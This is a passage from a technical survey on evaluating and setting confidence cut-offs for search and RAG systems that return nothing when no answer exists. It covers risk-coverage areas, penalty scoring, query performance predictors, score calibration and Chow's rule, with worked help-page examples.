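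Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, whose abstaining reranker appeared earlier, use a related plot called the performance-abstention curve. It shows the average quality of the remaining rankings as the system abstains more often, and if quality is simply right or wrong, it is the risk-coverage curve turned over. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then rescale the area:

normalised area = (area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

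A value of 0 means that abstaining at random would do as well, 1 matches a perfect confidence score, and a negative value means that abstention makes the average result worse. The help-page search would score about 0.81, which makes it look better than it is. The best of the four confidence scores that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested averaged 0.37 across 22 models and six datasets, although they used a finer-grained measure of ranking quality.

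Some ranking measures are undefined for an unanswerable query. For example, nDCG divides a ranking's score by the best possible score, which is zero when no document is relevant. The tester has to assign such queries a value, usually zero, before drawing the curve. If they are left out, the test measures whether the system detects poor rankings and provides little evidence of whether it can recognize that no relevant document exists.

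The area also weights confident errors heavily. Among 1,000 results sorted by confidence, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in 501st place, because it counts towards the risk at every level of coverage and is the only source of risk at the lowest level. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found an image recognition case in which one method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another but a worse area, because of a few confident errors out of 446. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

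This problem especially affects tests of absence, because if a query is wrongly labelled unanswerable, a good system's confident, correct answer counts as an error near the top of the list. A few such labels can noticeably worsen the better system's area under the curve.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors by the total number of queries instead of the number answered. The resulting area is the average share of all queries that end in an undetected error, and the error in first place now counts only twice as much as the one in 501st. They show that it can be calculated from AUROC and from a, the system's accuracy with no cut-off:

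area = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

Here AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For the help-page search, AUROC is about 0.89 and a is 0.6, so the area is 0.11. Only a better ranker could remove the second term, which is 0.08. When Traub and colleagues used this area instead of the older one, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six datasets.

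AUROC alone ignores how many good cases there are. If a fault made the search return wrong results with very low confidence on 100 queries it used to answer correctly, AUROC could rise. Adding obviously off-topic queries also raises it. A paper should also state what it counts as a good case, because separating right answers from wrong ones is a different task from separating answerable queries from unanswerable ones.

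Any area under a curve averages over cut-offs that nobody would use. A firm that can tolerate only 5% risk doesn't need to know how the system performs at 31%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from their mass spectra, therefore also reports the coverage at a target risk. For the help-page search, the coverage at 5% risk is 40%. That figure is reliable only if the tester sets the cut-off on one set of queries and measures coverage and risk on another.

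### Charging more for an error than for silence

A penalty score gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and subtracts k points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 4, answering raises the expected score only when p is above 80%. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentives are the same if declining earns k/(k + 1) points and wrong answers earn 0, and they find that version easier to understand. Choosing a penalty that reflects the real consequences of errors is part of designing the cut-off.

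The table gives the average score per query for the help-page search at three of its settings. A system that never answers scores 0 throughout.

| Penalty | Answer only above | No cut-off | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.00 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −0.61 | 0.20 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is plain accuracy, and having no cut-off scores best. The moderate cut-off scores best at a penalty of 1, and the strict one scores best at 4 and 9. At a penalty of 9, the moderate cut-off scores worse than declining every query.

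Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied this kind of score to three commercial RAG products in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions three times. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. Accuracy on attempted queries hardly differed between the products, at 97% to 98%. On the 18 unanswerable questions, however, Google's product answered 98.1% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's 16.7%. Google's ranked first on plain accuracy, partly because 33 of its 53 answers to those questions were correct from what the model had learned in training. Do Rosario and colleagues counted such answers as errors because the documents did not support them. With a penalty of 4, OpenAI's product scored 0.86, Google's 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.77, and with a penalty of 9, Google's dropped to last.

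Those scores still understate the difference, since only 1.8% of the questions were unanswerable. With 30% unanswerable, as in the help-page test, the published counts imply scores of about 0.36 for OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's products and −0.56 for Google's, assuming each product behaved the same way on each kind of question. These rough estimates rest on 18 questions, enough to distinguish Google's product from the other two but not to rank those two. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and the comparison was also uneven because only OpenAI's and Google's products received instructions on how to decline.

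A mild penalty for wrong answers changes little. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried negative marking on multiple-choice tests with 31 models, and the rankings stayed close to those from plain accuracy. This is partly because the penalty was small. On a question with four options, a wrong answer lost a third of a point, so answering raised the expected score whenever a model was more than 25% confident, the odds of a blind guess. Models that behave very differently can also get the same score under a single penalty. The index in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, is 100 times the difference between right and wrong answers, divided by the number of questions. A model that never answers scores 0, and so does one that answers everything and is wrong half the time.

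Kalai and colleagues recommend telling the model the penalty so that it can adjust how often it abstains, but models may not adjust well. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Dongsun Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a scoring rule under which answering raised the expected score only above 75% confidence. All 12 scored below a system that always abstains. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon notes that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but they too scored below a system that always abstains at thresholds of 75% and 90%. Any table of penalty scores should therefore include such a system as a baseline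 that a useful product has to beat.

### What an empty result is worth

In the help-page test the search returned nothing 310 times, and for 70 of those queries a page existed. An empty result was therefore wrong 23% of the time. That figure holds only for a test in which 70% of queries are answerable. For any other mix, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer exists even though the search found nothing:

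P(answer exists | nothing found) = p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)S]

Here p is the chance, before the search, that the collection holds an answer, and S is the share of unanswerable queries for which the search returns nothing. R is recall, the share of answerable queries for which the search finds the answer. The formula assumes the search returns nothing for the other answerable queries. If it sometimes returns a wrong page instead, the needless-abstention rate replaces 1 − R.

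Suppose a query is as likely to have an answer as not, and the search correctly returns nothing for 95% of unanswerable queries. With 90% recall, the chance that an answer exists despite an empty result is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5%. With 50% recall, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.475), or about 34%, more than three times as high.

| Recall | Chance beforehand 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 34% | 83% |
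| 90% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

The right-hand column matters when the user has good reason to expect an answer. If an employee is 90% sure that the firm has a page on parental leave, and a search with 90% recall finds nothing, the employee should still think there is about an even chance that the page exists.

The rate of correct silence on unanswerable queries affects the reliability of an empty result much less than recall does. Lowering that rate from 95% to 80% raises the share of empty results that are wrong only from 9.5% to 11%. It has far more effect on the reliability of a positive result, especially when real cases are very rare, as they often are for AI monitors. A developer who reduces false answers by making the search more reluctant to answer may therefore make its empty results less informative, because the lost recall matters more than the extra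 correct silence.

A system that reports "nothing found" should also report the measured recall of its search, as in "I searched 10,000 help pages and found nothing about parking in Zanzibar. In tests, this search found the page for 90% of questions that had one." Recall must be measured over the whole pipeline. If the retriever finds 90% of the qualifying pages and the reranker's cut-off keeps 95% of those, recall is 85.5%. If an answer was as likely as not to exist before the search, there is still a 13% chance that one exists after the search finds nothing.

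Recall is also easy to overstate. In the earlier example, judges who read only the top ten results missed the answers to 80 of the 800 answerable queries. They would count only the other 720 as answerable and report the retriever's recall as 100% instead of 90%. To measure recall properly, the tester needs qualifying pages found some other way, such as by a different search method or by someone who knows the collection.

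A second search that also returns nothing is stronger evidence that no answer exists only if it can find pages the first one misses. Suppose each search has 90% recall and correctly returns nothing for 95% of queries that have no answer. If the two failed independently, two empty results would lower the chance that an answer exists from 50% to about 1%. But real searches often miss the same pages. Two keyword searches for "Zanzibar parking" could both miss a page headed "Leaving your car in Stone Town", so an evaluation should report the combined recall of the two searches, measured on the same test queries.

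## Predicting from the search results that a query has failed

The measures in the previous section need test queries whose answers someone has already checked, but a live search has only the query, the results and their scores. Research on query performance prediction (QPP) uses these to estimate how good a ranking is without human relevance judgments. An abstaining system could return nothing whenever this estimate falls below a cut-off. Most QPP researchers, however, wanted to find queries that a search engine handles badly even though the collection contains relevant documents.

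### The classic predictors

Good results tend to be about one thing. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*, turned that observation into a score called clarity, which compares the words in the results with the words in the whole collection:

clarity = Σ P(w|Q) · log₂ [P(w|Q) / P(w|C)]

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. P(w|C) is the word's share of all the text in the collection, and P(w|Q) is its share of the text in the results, with better-matching documents counting for more. Clarity is zero when the results use words in the same proportions as the collection, and it grows as the results concentrate on words that are unusual elsewhere. A query about changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits, and the word that contributed most was "bank", which the query did not contain. A vaguer query, "What adjustments should be made once federal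 action occurs?", scored 0.37 bits.

On five sets of TREC queries, the rank correlation between clarity and average precision, a measure of ranking quality, ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.5, a predictor's scores correctly identify which of two random queries has the better-ranked results roughly two times in three. A much simpler predictor, the average rarity of the query's words, had correlations of 0.29 to 0.47 on the same sets.

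Weighted information gain (WIG) came from Zhou and Croft (2007), in *Query Performance Prediction in Web Search Environments*. They began with the average log-probability that the top documents match the query, but that figure is not comparable between queries, which is also the trouble with raw BM25 scores. They therefore subtracted the figure for an imaginary average document, made by joining the whole collection into one text. The result is

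WIG = (1/K) · Σ_D Σ_ξ λ_ξ · log [P(ξ|D) / P(ξ|C)]

where D runs over the top K documents and ξ over the words and phrases in the query. The fraction compares how common each word or phrase is in the document and in the collection. The weight λ_ξ shrinks as the query gets longer, so that long queries do not score higher for their length alone.

Normalized query commitment (NQC) looks at how far the top scores spread out:

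NQC = standard deviation of the top k scores / score of the whole collection

If a few documents score well above the rest, the ranker has probably separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) gives weighted information gain (WIG) as the average of the top k scores minus the score of the whole collection.

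Other predictors alter the query or the documents and measure how much the results change. In *Juru at TREC 2004*, Yom-Tov, Fine and colleagues (2004) compared the top results for a full query with the top results for each of its words alone. Zhou and Croft's query feedback method extracts the 20 words that best distinguish the results from the collection, searches again with those words, and counts how many of the original results come back. For "prostate cancer treatments", on which the search engine did well, the five strongest words were "prostate", "cancer", "treatment", "men" and "therapy". For "Cruise ship damage sea life", on which it did badly, they were "cruise", "ship", "vessel", "sea" and "passenger", with nothing about damage. A third test, for searches with only one correct page, adds noise to the top 100 documents 100,000 times and records how often the first one stays first.

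None of these predictions is precise for a single query. In *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025), predictions of nDCG for BM25 rankings were off by 0.167 on average, while the actual nDCG averaged 0.511.

### Two predictors worked by hand

The help-page searches from earlier illustrate how WIG and NQC work. The table gives plausible scores for the top five results of each query. The third row repeats the Zanzibar search after someone adds a page about parking in Zanzibar that mentions each word three times.

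| Search | Top five BM25 scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Collection's score | WIG | NQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reset password, answer ranked first | 4.7, 4.4, 4.3, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.28 | 0.264 | 1.71 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| Zanzibar parking, no page exists | 8.8, 6.5, 5.6, 5.6, 5.6 | 6.42 | 1.24 | 0.256 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Zanzibar parking, page added | 20.3, 8.3, 6.5, 5.6, 5.6 | 9.26 | 5.61 | 0.263 | 9.0 | 21 |

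For the password query, the five scores differ from their mean of 4.28 by 0.42, 0.12, 0.02, −0.28 and −0.28. The squares of these differences average 0.070, so the standard deviation is 0.264. The collection's score, 1.71, is the BM25 score of all 10,000 pages treated as one page. The figures here assume that the original collection contains "parking" 300 times, "reset" 3,000 times and "password" 4,500 times. Dividing 0.264 by 1.71 gives an NQC of 0.15, and subtracting 1.71 from 4.28 gives a WIG of 2.6.

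Both predictors rise when the Zanzibar page appears, so they respond to whether an answer is present. But both score the Zanzibar search without an answer far higher than the successful password search, so any cut-off that rejects that Zanzibar search also rejects the password search. Normalising makes this worse. The division increases the Zanzibar spread from about five times the password spread to about 31 times, because a word that occurs once in 10,000 pages adds almost nothing to the collection's score.

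These two queries show why a predictor could work well on ordinary test queries and fail when the answer is absent. A rare word makes the right page easy to find if the page exists, which is why rarity correlates with success in TREC data, but it also makes such a page less likely to exist. Because the two queries were chosen to illustrate this problem, they can't show how often it happens.

### What changed with embedding search

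Score-based predictors work less well on neural rankers, which include embedding search and most modern rerankers. *RAQG-QPP* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) notes that the distribution of scores heavily affects these predictors, particularly when a ranker's scores have fixed bounds. Scores from the E5 models fall in a narrow band, which leaves little spread to measure.

The softmax loss also doesn't constrain the overall level of each query's scores, so the top score may carry little information about relevance. Shifting all of a query's scores equally doesn't change their standard deviation, but the standard deviation doesn't reveal whether a relevant answer exists either. A model that had learned this objective perfectly could give the same NQC to a query with a good match and to one whose candidates are all almost certainly irrelevant.

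One argument for trusting the top score is that neural retrievers' scores reflect relevance more accurately than those of keyword search. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025), a study of searches that an AI agent runs while answering a question, uses the top score as a predictor for neural retrievers for this reason. Abdallah and colleagues, whose low AUROC figures appeared earlier in the discussion of calibration, provide the best test of the idea. They ran 14 retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark of about 1,400 queries for which finding the right document takes some reasoning. Its 12 tasks include questions from Stack Exchange sites, programming problems and mathematical theorems. They counted a query as a success if a relevant document reached the top k results, and measured how well the top score separated successes from failures. Here are the results for six of the retrievers, with k set to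 10.

| Retriever | Ranking quality (nDCG@10) | AUROC of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.145 | 0.602 |
| BGE | 0.137 | 0.538 |
| SBERT | 0.149 | 0.544 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.179 | 0.546 |
| GTE-Qwen1.5 | 0.225 | 0.594 |
| Diver | 0.294 | 0.584 |

The 13 embedding models scored between 0.528 and 0.594, and keyword search scored higher than all of them. Abdallah and colleagues found no evidence that systems that rank better also produce more informative scores. Diver ranked documents about twice as well as BM25, but its top score predicted whether a query had succeeded slightly less well.

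An AUROC of 0.54 is almost useless for abstention. If the top scores of failed and successful queries form two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejects half the failures would also reject about 44% of the successes. With BM25's AUROC of 0.60, it would reject about 36%. Abdallah and colleagues tested only the top score, so spread or coherence might do better, and BRIGHT is an unusually difficult benchmark. On easier queries, *Breaking Flat* (Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly, 2026) found that score-based predictors compared queries fairly well on average across eight rankers, some of them neural.

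Tian and colleagues tried to rescue the old predictors by running them on several versions of the query. Where φ is a predictor such as NQC, their estimate for query Q is

(1 − λ) · φ(Q) + λ · Σ σ(Q, Q′) · φ(Q′) / Σ σ(Q, Q′)

The sums run over the variants Q′, and σ measures how much a variant's results overlap with the original query's. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the variants count. Some variants come from a log of real searches, and a language model writes others using those as examples. BM25 can run the variants even if the system under test is a neural ranker, which gives the predictor the kind of scores it is suited to. On two sets of TREC queries, this method improved on the best earlier variant method by up to 30% for neural rankers such as MonoT5.

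A drawback of the method for abstaining systems is that averaging over variants can raise the prediction for an unanswerable query. Variants of "Zanzibar parking", for example, might well include "Lisbon parking" and "visitor parking". These searches would succeed, and the variants would get high weights because their results would overlap heavily with the original's.

The score-based predictors also correlate only weakly with the quality of the final answer in a RAG system. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), NQC's correlations with passage usefulness and answer quality ranged from −0.13 to 0.12. When Dado and colleagues predicted how much retrieval improves an answer, WIG and NQC reached correlations of about 0.2 at most. Search predictors can't fully predict this improvement, since good passages don't help if the model already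 knows the answer. Their trained models that read the passages did much better, and those that also read the answer did best.

### Predictors that read the results

BERT-QPP trains BERT, a small language model, to predict a ranking's score on a chosen measure from the query and the top document. Its success depends heavily on the labels. The usual training set, MS MARCO, has real Bing queries with about one labelled relevant passage each, so a ranking that puts a different but equally good passage first counts as a failure.

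QPP-GenRE predicts ranking quality without learning from past rankings. A language model judges whether each top passage is relevant, and the method calculates a score from those judgments. If the model accepts three of the top ten passages, the predicted precision is 0.3. The method requires one judgment per passage.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, tested whether a reranker could supply the estimate itself. Their rerankers were language models that read 100 passages from BM25 and wrote out a ranking. These models produce no scores, so WIG and NQC can't be used. When simply asked for a confidence figure along with the ranking, the models gave more than 0.8 for most queries, however good the ranking was, and larger models were no better.

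Repeating the task worked better. Guo and colleagues had the reranker produce one ranking without randomness and 20 with some, then measured how closely the 20 agreed with the first. Across four models, this agreement had a rank correlation of 0.34 to 0.39 with ranking quality, compared with 0.27 to 0.37 for QPP-GenRE, though QPP-GenRE predicted precision better for three of the four. Guo and colleagues point out two weaknesses of using agreement. The first is that a model can make the same mistake every time. A reranker that always put the hotel-rates page first for "Zanzibar parking" would get a high score for consistency. The second is that when many passages are relevant, a model may order them differently between runs, which lowers agreement even if the ranking is good.

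Guo and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter reranker to assess its own rankings in two ways. Verb-Num adds a single number after the ranking, and Verb-List marks each top passage as relevant (1) or not (0). The table compares them with the other predictors on four years of TREC queries. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual quality, with the queries sorted into ten groups by predicted score.

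| Predictor | Rank correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-QPP, original labels | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| BERT-QPP, extra labels | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| QPP-GenRE | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| QPP-GenRE with a 32-billion-parameter judge | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Verb-Num | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Verb-List | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The extra labels came from a larger language model, which judged the top ten passages for 40,000 training queries. Training on these labels improved BERT-QPP from useless to mediocre. Verb-Num and Verb-List used the same labels, so their lead over QPP-GenRE reflects both this training and the method. Both also need little extra computation, since they add only a few words of output to a ranking that the system had to produce anyway. Verb-Num's correlation means that it would correctly pick which of two queries has the better ranking about 70% of the time. For an abstaining system, Verb-List looks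 more promising, since its numbers are closer to the truth and a list of zeros is easy to interpret.

### Hard queries and empty ones

A query is hard if a qualifying candidate exists but the system ranks it badly, and empty if no such candidate exists. Both can produce the same ten useless results, but searching again can help only with a hard query.

The standard evaluation of QPP covers hard queries but not empty ones, which have no relevant documents. As Santra and colleagues describe it, testers correlate predicted with actual ranking quality over a set of queries, commonly the 97 from two years of a TREC track. Measures such as nDCG are undefined for empty queries, so there is no actual quality to predict. The BRIGHT queries also all have relevant documents.

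*VQPP* (Lutu, Poesina and Ionescu, 2026), a benchmark for video search, shows that a QPP method can perform well without detecting whether a relevant answer exists. Each query is a caption with exactly one correct video among thousands. On both datasets and with both search systems, the most accurate predictor was a trained BERT model whose only input was the query text, which beat predictors that examined the retrieved videos. Such a model can learn to recognise vague captions, but its output would not change if the correct video were deleted from the collection.

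Predictors that do use the results can also fail on empty queries, because the results can be coherent but about the wrong subject. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues had 43 versions of each query, written by different research groups. For a topic on the financial health of the telephone company MCI, one version was "Multiport Communications Interface", apparently from a program that expanded the initials wrongly. It had high clarity and an average precision of zero, and Cronen-Townsend and colleagues accept that clarity cannot detect this kind of failure. Empty queries often produce similar lists. The results for "Zanzibar parking" are nearly all about parking, so their language would differ sharply from that of the collection. Query feedback could fail in the same way, since words drawn from these pages would probably bring back many of the same pages.

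Researchers tried query performance prediction on empty queries in the mid-2000s. They trained an estimator on the agreement between a query's top results and those of its sub-queries, and reported that it helped to detect queries with no relevant content in TREC collections. This is encouraging for keyword search, where a query whose words never occur together gives conflicting sub-query results, but it isn't evidence that the method works with embedding models. None of the newer evaluations described in this section reports results for empty queries separately, so a builder can't tell from their correlations how often a predictor would catch one.

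If an answering model receives only the top ten passages and none is relevant, it is in the same position as if the collection held no relevant document. Abdallah and colleagues tested whether the top score predicts this kind of failure on BRIGHT, and found it close to useless. The top score might work better for detecting queries on subjects that a collection doesn't cover at all, since nothing in the collection would come close to them. Near misses such as "Zanzibar parking" are likely to be harder to detect.

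Predictors that judge each passage seem most likely to work on empty queries, because they can reject every candidate. But each judgment is another chance for error. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of irrelevant passages and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten passages for 65% of empty queries. With a 2% error rate, it will still do so for 18%. Guo and colleagues found that QPP-GenRE tended to overestimate quality because it accepted many highly ranked but irrelevant passages. One wrongly accepted passage shifts the estimate only slightly when a query has relevant passages, but it can turn a correct abstention into a false answer when the query has none.

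A builder can measure this with the page-removal pairs described earlier. The builder runs the predictor on queries that succeed, on hard queries, and on the same queries after removing every qualifying page ("empty" queries), then computes AUROC for each pair of groups. If the predictor gives 0.8 to every success and 0.3 to every hard or empty query, its AUROC is 1 for successes against empty queries and 0.5 for hard queries against empty ones. Such a predictor could safely withhold bad results, but it would give no basis for telling a user that the collection lacks an answer.

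### When a weak prediction is still useful

Predictions that are too weak to justify abstention can still be useful for deciding when to put more effort into a query. Without a cut-off, the help-page search from the previous section returned 600 right results and 400 wrong ones. For a predictor with an AUROC of 0.70 and the same bell curves as before, a cut-off that flags 80% of the failures also flags 54% of the successes.

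| If the system's response to a flag is | For the 320 flagged failures | For the 324 flagged successes |
|---|---|---|
| to return nothing | 320 wrong results withheld | 324 right answers lost |
| to search again in other words | 320 chances to find a better page | 324 unneeded searches |

Abstaining on the flagged queries would lose slightly more right answers than it would prevent wrong ones. Searching again takes some time and computing, but 356 queries don't need it, and the system doesn't have to know whether a flagged query is hard or has no relevant answer. The second search might find "Leaving your car in Stone Town". If it doesn't, a slower evidence check can decide whether to abstain. The system should keep the first results until that check is done, because a reworded search can also return worse results.

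A prediction can also be one input to a trained confidence score. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses linear regression to combine several predictors, including measures of how readable the passages are and how predictable their text is to a language model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues similarly fit a regression on sorted reranker scores. For abstention, the training data need to include queries with no relevant answer, or the regression will again learn to predict query difficulty.

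Averages over many searches are more reliable than single predictions, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction. The firm could group a month of searches by subject and look at the subjects with the lowest average predictions. If parking had a low average, the people who maintain the help site could check that subject first for missing pages, though the average alone wouldn't prove that any were missing.

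## Setting a cut-off below which the system reports nothing

However a system measures its confidence, someone has to choose the level below which it returns nothing. The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong help page wastes five minutes of an employee's time, while an empty result costs one minute because the employee has to ask a colleague. If p is the chance that the top page is right, showing it wastes 5(1 − p) minutes on average. That is less than one minute only when p is above 80%. In general, the system should return its best result only if

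p > 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of a wrong result)

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. It is consistent with the penalty scores described earlier. Compared with abstaining, a right page saves one minute and a wrong page loses four, which is equivalent to a penalty of 4.

The rule assumes the same loss for every abstention, but an employee who asks for something that doesn't exist may lose nothing by getting an empty result. If the employee loses a minute only when the top page was right, the average loss from abstaining is p minutes, and the system should answer when 5(1 − p) is less than p. This raises the cut-off slightly, to 83%.

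One system may need several cut-offs. For AI agents that act on search results, Singh and Pandey recommend setting the cut-off by query type and intended action. If a wrong action is 100 times as bad as an abstention, Chow's rule requires 99% confidence to act. Singh and Pandey also include intermediate steps between acting and abstaining, such as adding a caveat, asking the user to clarify or passing the case to a person.

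### Turning a score into a probability

Chow's rule requires a probability, but most rankers produce a score on an arbitrary scale. To convert scores into probabilities, a developer runs a few hundred labelled queries through the system, records the confidence score for each and marks whether the top result was right. The set should include unanswerable queries, whose results always count as wrong. The developer then fits a curve that gives the chance of being right at each score.

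Platt scaling, mentioned earlier as a way to correct a softmax model's scores, fits an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

If the fit gives a = 2 and b = −3, a score of 1.5 means a 50% chance of being right and a score of 2.2 means 80%. The firm would set its cut-off at 2.2. The curve has only two numbers to fit, so it needs little data, but it will be wrong if the true relationship has another shape.

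Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose the developer sorts 500 queries by score into five bands of 100, and the top result is right for 10%, 40%, 30%, 75% and 90% of them, from the lowest band to the highest. The second and third bands are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns 35% to both. If the system should answer only when the top result has at least an 80% chance of being right, the cut-off falls at the bottom of the highest band. In practice the method works on individual queries instead of bands. Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, notes that the method's flexibility requires more calibration data, since the fitted steps may otherwise follow chance variations.

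Calibration can also worsen probabilities that are already accurate. Veselý applied Platt scaling to a small neural network that predicted whether a search had found a relevant page, and the average gap between predicted and actual success rose from 0.031 to 0.036. For a language model that judged the retrieved pages, the same procedure cut the gap from 0.249 to 0.041. Developers should therefore measure calibration before trying to correct it.

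Correcting one stage of a multi-stage pipeline may not be enough. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues, 2022) studies systems in which a retriever finds passages and a reader, a model trained to extract answers, works from them. In one example, the system had to check a claim about an album called *Hourglass*, but the retriever found passages about the device that measures time. The retriever assigned none of them more than 12% confidence, yet the reader assigned 82% confidence to the conclusion that they refuted the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues think this kind of overconfidence arises because readers are trained only on passages that contain the answer.

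They rescaled the confidence of both stages by adjusting their softmax temperatures. On one question-answering system, the average calibration gap was 37 percentage points before any correction. Adjusting only the reader's temperature reduced it to 8.6 points, and adjusting each stage's temperature separately reduced it to 10.3. Fitting both temperatures together, based on whether the final answer was right, reduced it to 2.9.

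Abstention improved much less, because accurate probabilities do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling lowered the area under the system's risk-coverage curve from 47.4 to 43.7, while a perfect confidence score would have lowered it to 26.7.

### Comparing the best answer with "no answer"

Some reading models also score "no answer", and that score can serve as a reference point for each query. The best-known example is BERT, which its developers adapted to SQuAD 2.0, a test that includes questions a paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. The model gives each word in the paragraph one score as the possible start of an answer and another as the possible end. A span's score is the start score of its first word plus the end score of its last word.

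For unanswerable questions, the developers trained the model to point to a marker at the very beginning of the input, outside the paragraph. The marker's start and end scores add up to the null score. The system answers only if

best span's score − null score > τ

where τ is a margin tuned on held-out questions. Take the question about the name of a 1937 treaty, whose plausible wrong answer was the Bald Eagle Protection Act. If that span scores 8.5 and the null score is 7.3, the difference is 1.2. With a margin of 2, the system correctly abstains, although the wrong answer scored higher than "no answer".

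Subtracting the null score also makes scores easier to compare across queries, because it removes any shift that affects both numbers equally. If an unusual question raised every score by 3, the span would score 11.5 and the null score would be 10.3, but the difference would still be 1.2. The method depends on a model trained on unanswerable examples, as the next section describes.

The usual way to tune τ is to maximise F1, which treats a wrong answer and a needless abstention as about equally bad. About half the questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set are unanswerable, so a τ tuned on that set also suits that mix. A firm that finds one error more harmful than the other, or gets fewer unanswerable queries, should choose the τ that minimises the average harm from errors on its own questions.

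### A cut-off for rerankers without a null score

Most rerankers produce only a list of scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared four ways to turn such a list into a confidence value. Three are simple formulas: the highest score, the standard deviation of the scores, and the gap between the top two. The fourth is a linear regression that predicts the quality of the ranking from all the scores in order:

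confidence = β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

The highest score and the gap between the top two scores are special cases of this formula. Fitting the weights to labelled queries sets how much the overall level of the scores counts relative to the differences between them.

They tested 22 open models on six datasets in English, French and Chinese. Each query came with ten candidates, of which one to five were relevant. They fitted the regression on 80% of the queries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with five random splits. The table shows the normalised area introduced earlier, averaged over the models. A value of 0 means no better than abstaining at random, and 1 means perfect.

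| Dataset | Relevant candidates per query | Highest score | Spread | Top-two gap | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciDocs | 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| AskUbuntu | 3.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| StackOverflow | 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Alloprof | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| CMedQA | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| mMARCO | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
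| Average | | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The regression had the best average and performed best on four datasets. The gap between the top two scores worked well on StackOverflow and mMARCO, where most queries have one relevant candidate, and poorly on SciDocs, where queries typically have five. When several candidates are relevant, the second score should be close to the first, so a small gap doesn't indicate failure.

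The regression needs few labelled queries. With one of the models, it began to outperform the spread after 9 to 80 labelled queries, depending on the dataset, and after 38 on average. Its cut-offs also produced close to the intended abstention rate on new queries from the same dataset. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues aimed to abstain on half the StackOverflow queries, the actual rate was off by 1.8 percentage points on average.

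The advantage disappeared when a regression fitted on one dataset was tested on the other five. The regression averaged 0.28, slightly below the spread's 0.30. Fitting on SciDocs gave the worst result, 0.12, because the weights had adapted to queries with about five relevant candidates. A firm that can't label its own queries might therefore do better with the spread.

Better rerankers also tended to produce more useful confidence values, with a correlation of 0.73 between ranking quality and normalised area across all models and datasets. Abdallah and colleagues found no such link when they used the top score alone on harder queries, so a strong ranker doesn't guarantee an informative score.

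Every query in the study had at least one relevant candidate among its ten, so the results do not directly show how often the regression would detect a list with no relevant candidates.

### Newer results on score-based cut-offs

In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested 11 retrievers on 28 datasets to measure how well several scores predicted whether any relevant document had reached the top 25. On the BRIGHT queries, the embedding models' top scores were again little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57. Using the gap between the first and 25th scores instead raised the AUROC to between 0.61 and 0.65. Measures of spread did about as well, so replacing the top score mattered much more than which of these measures replaced it.

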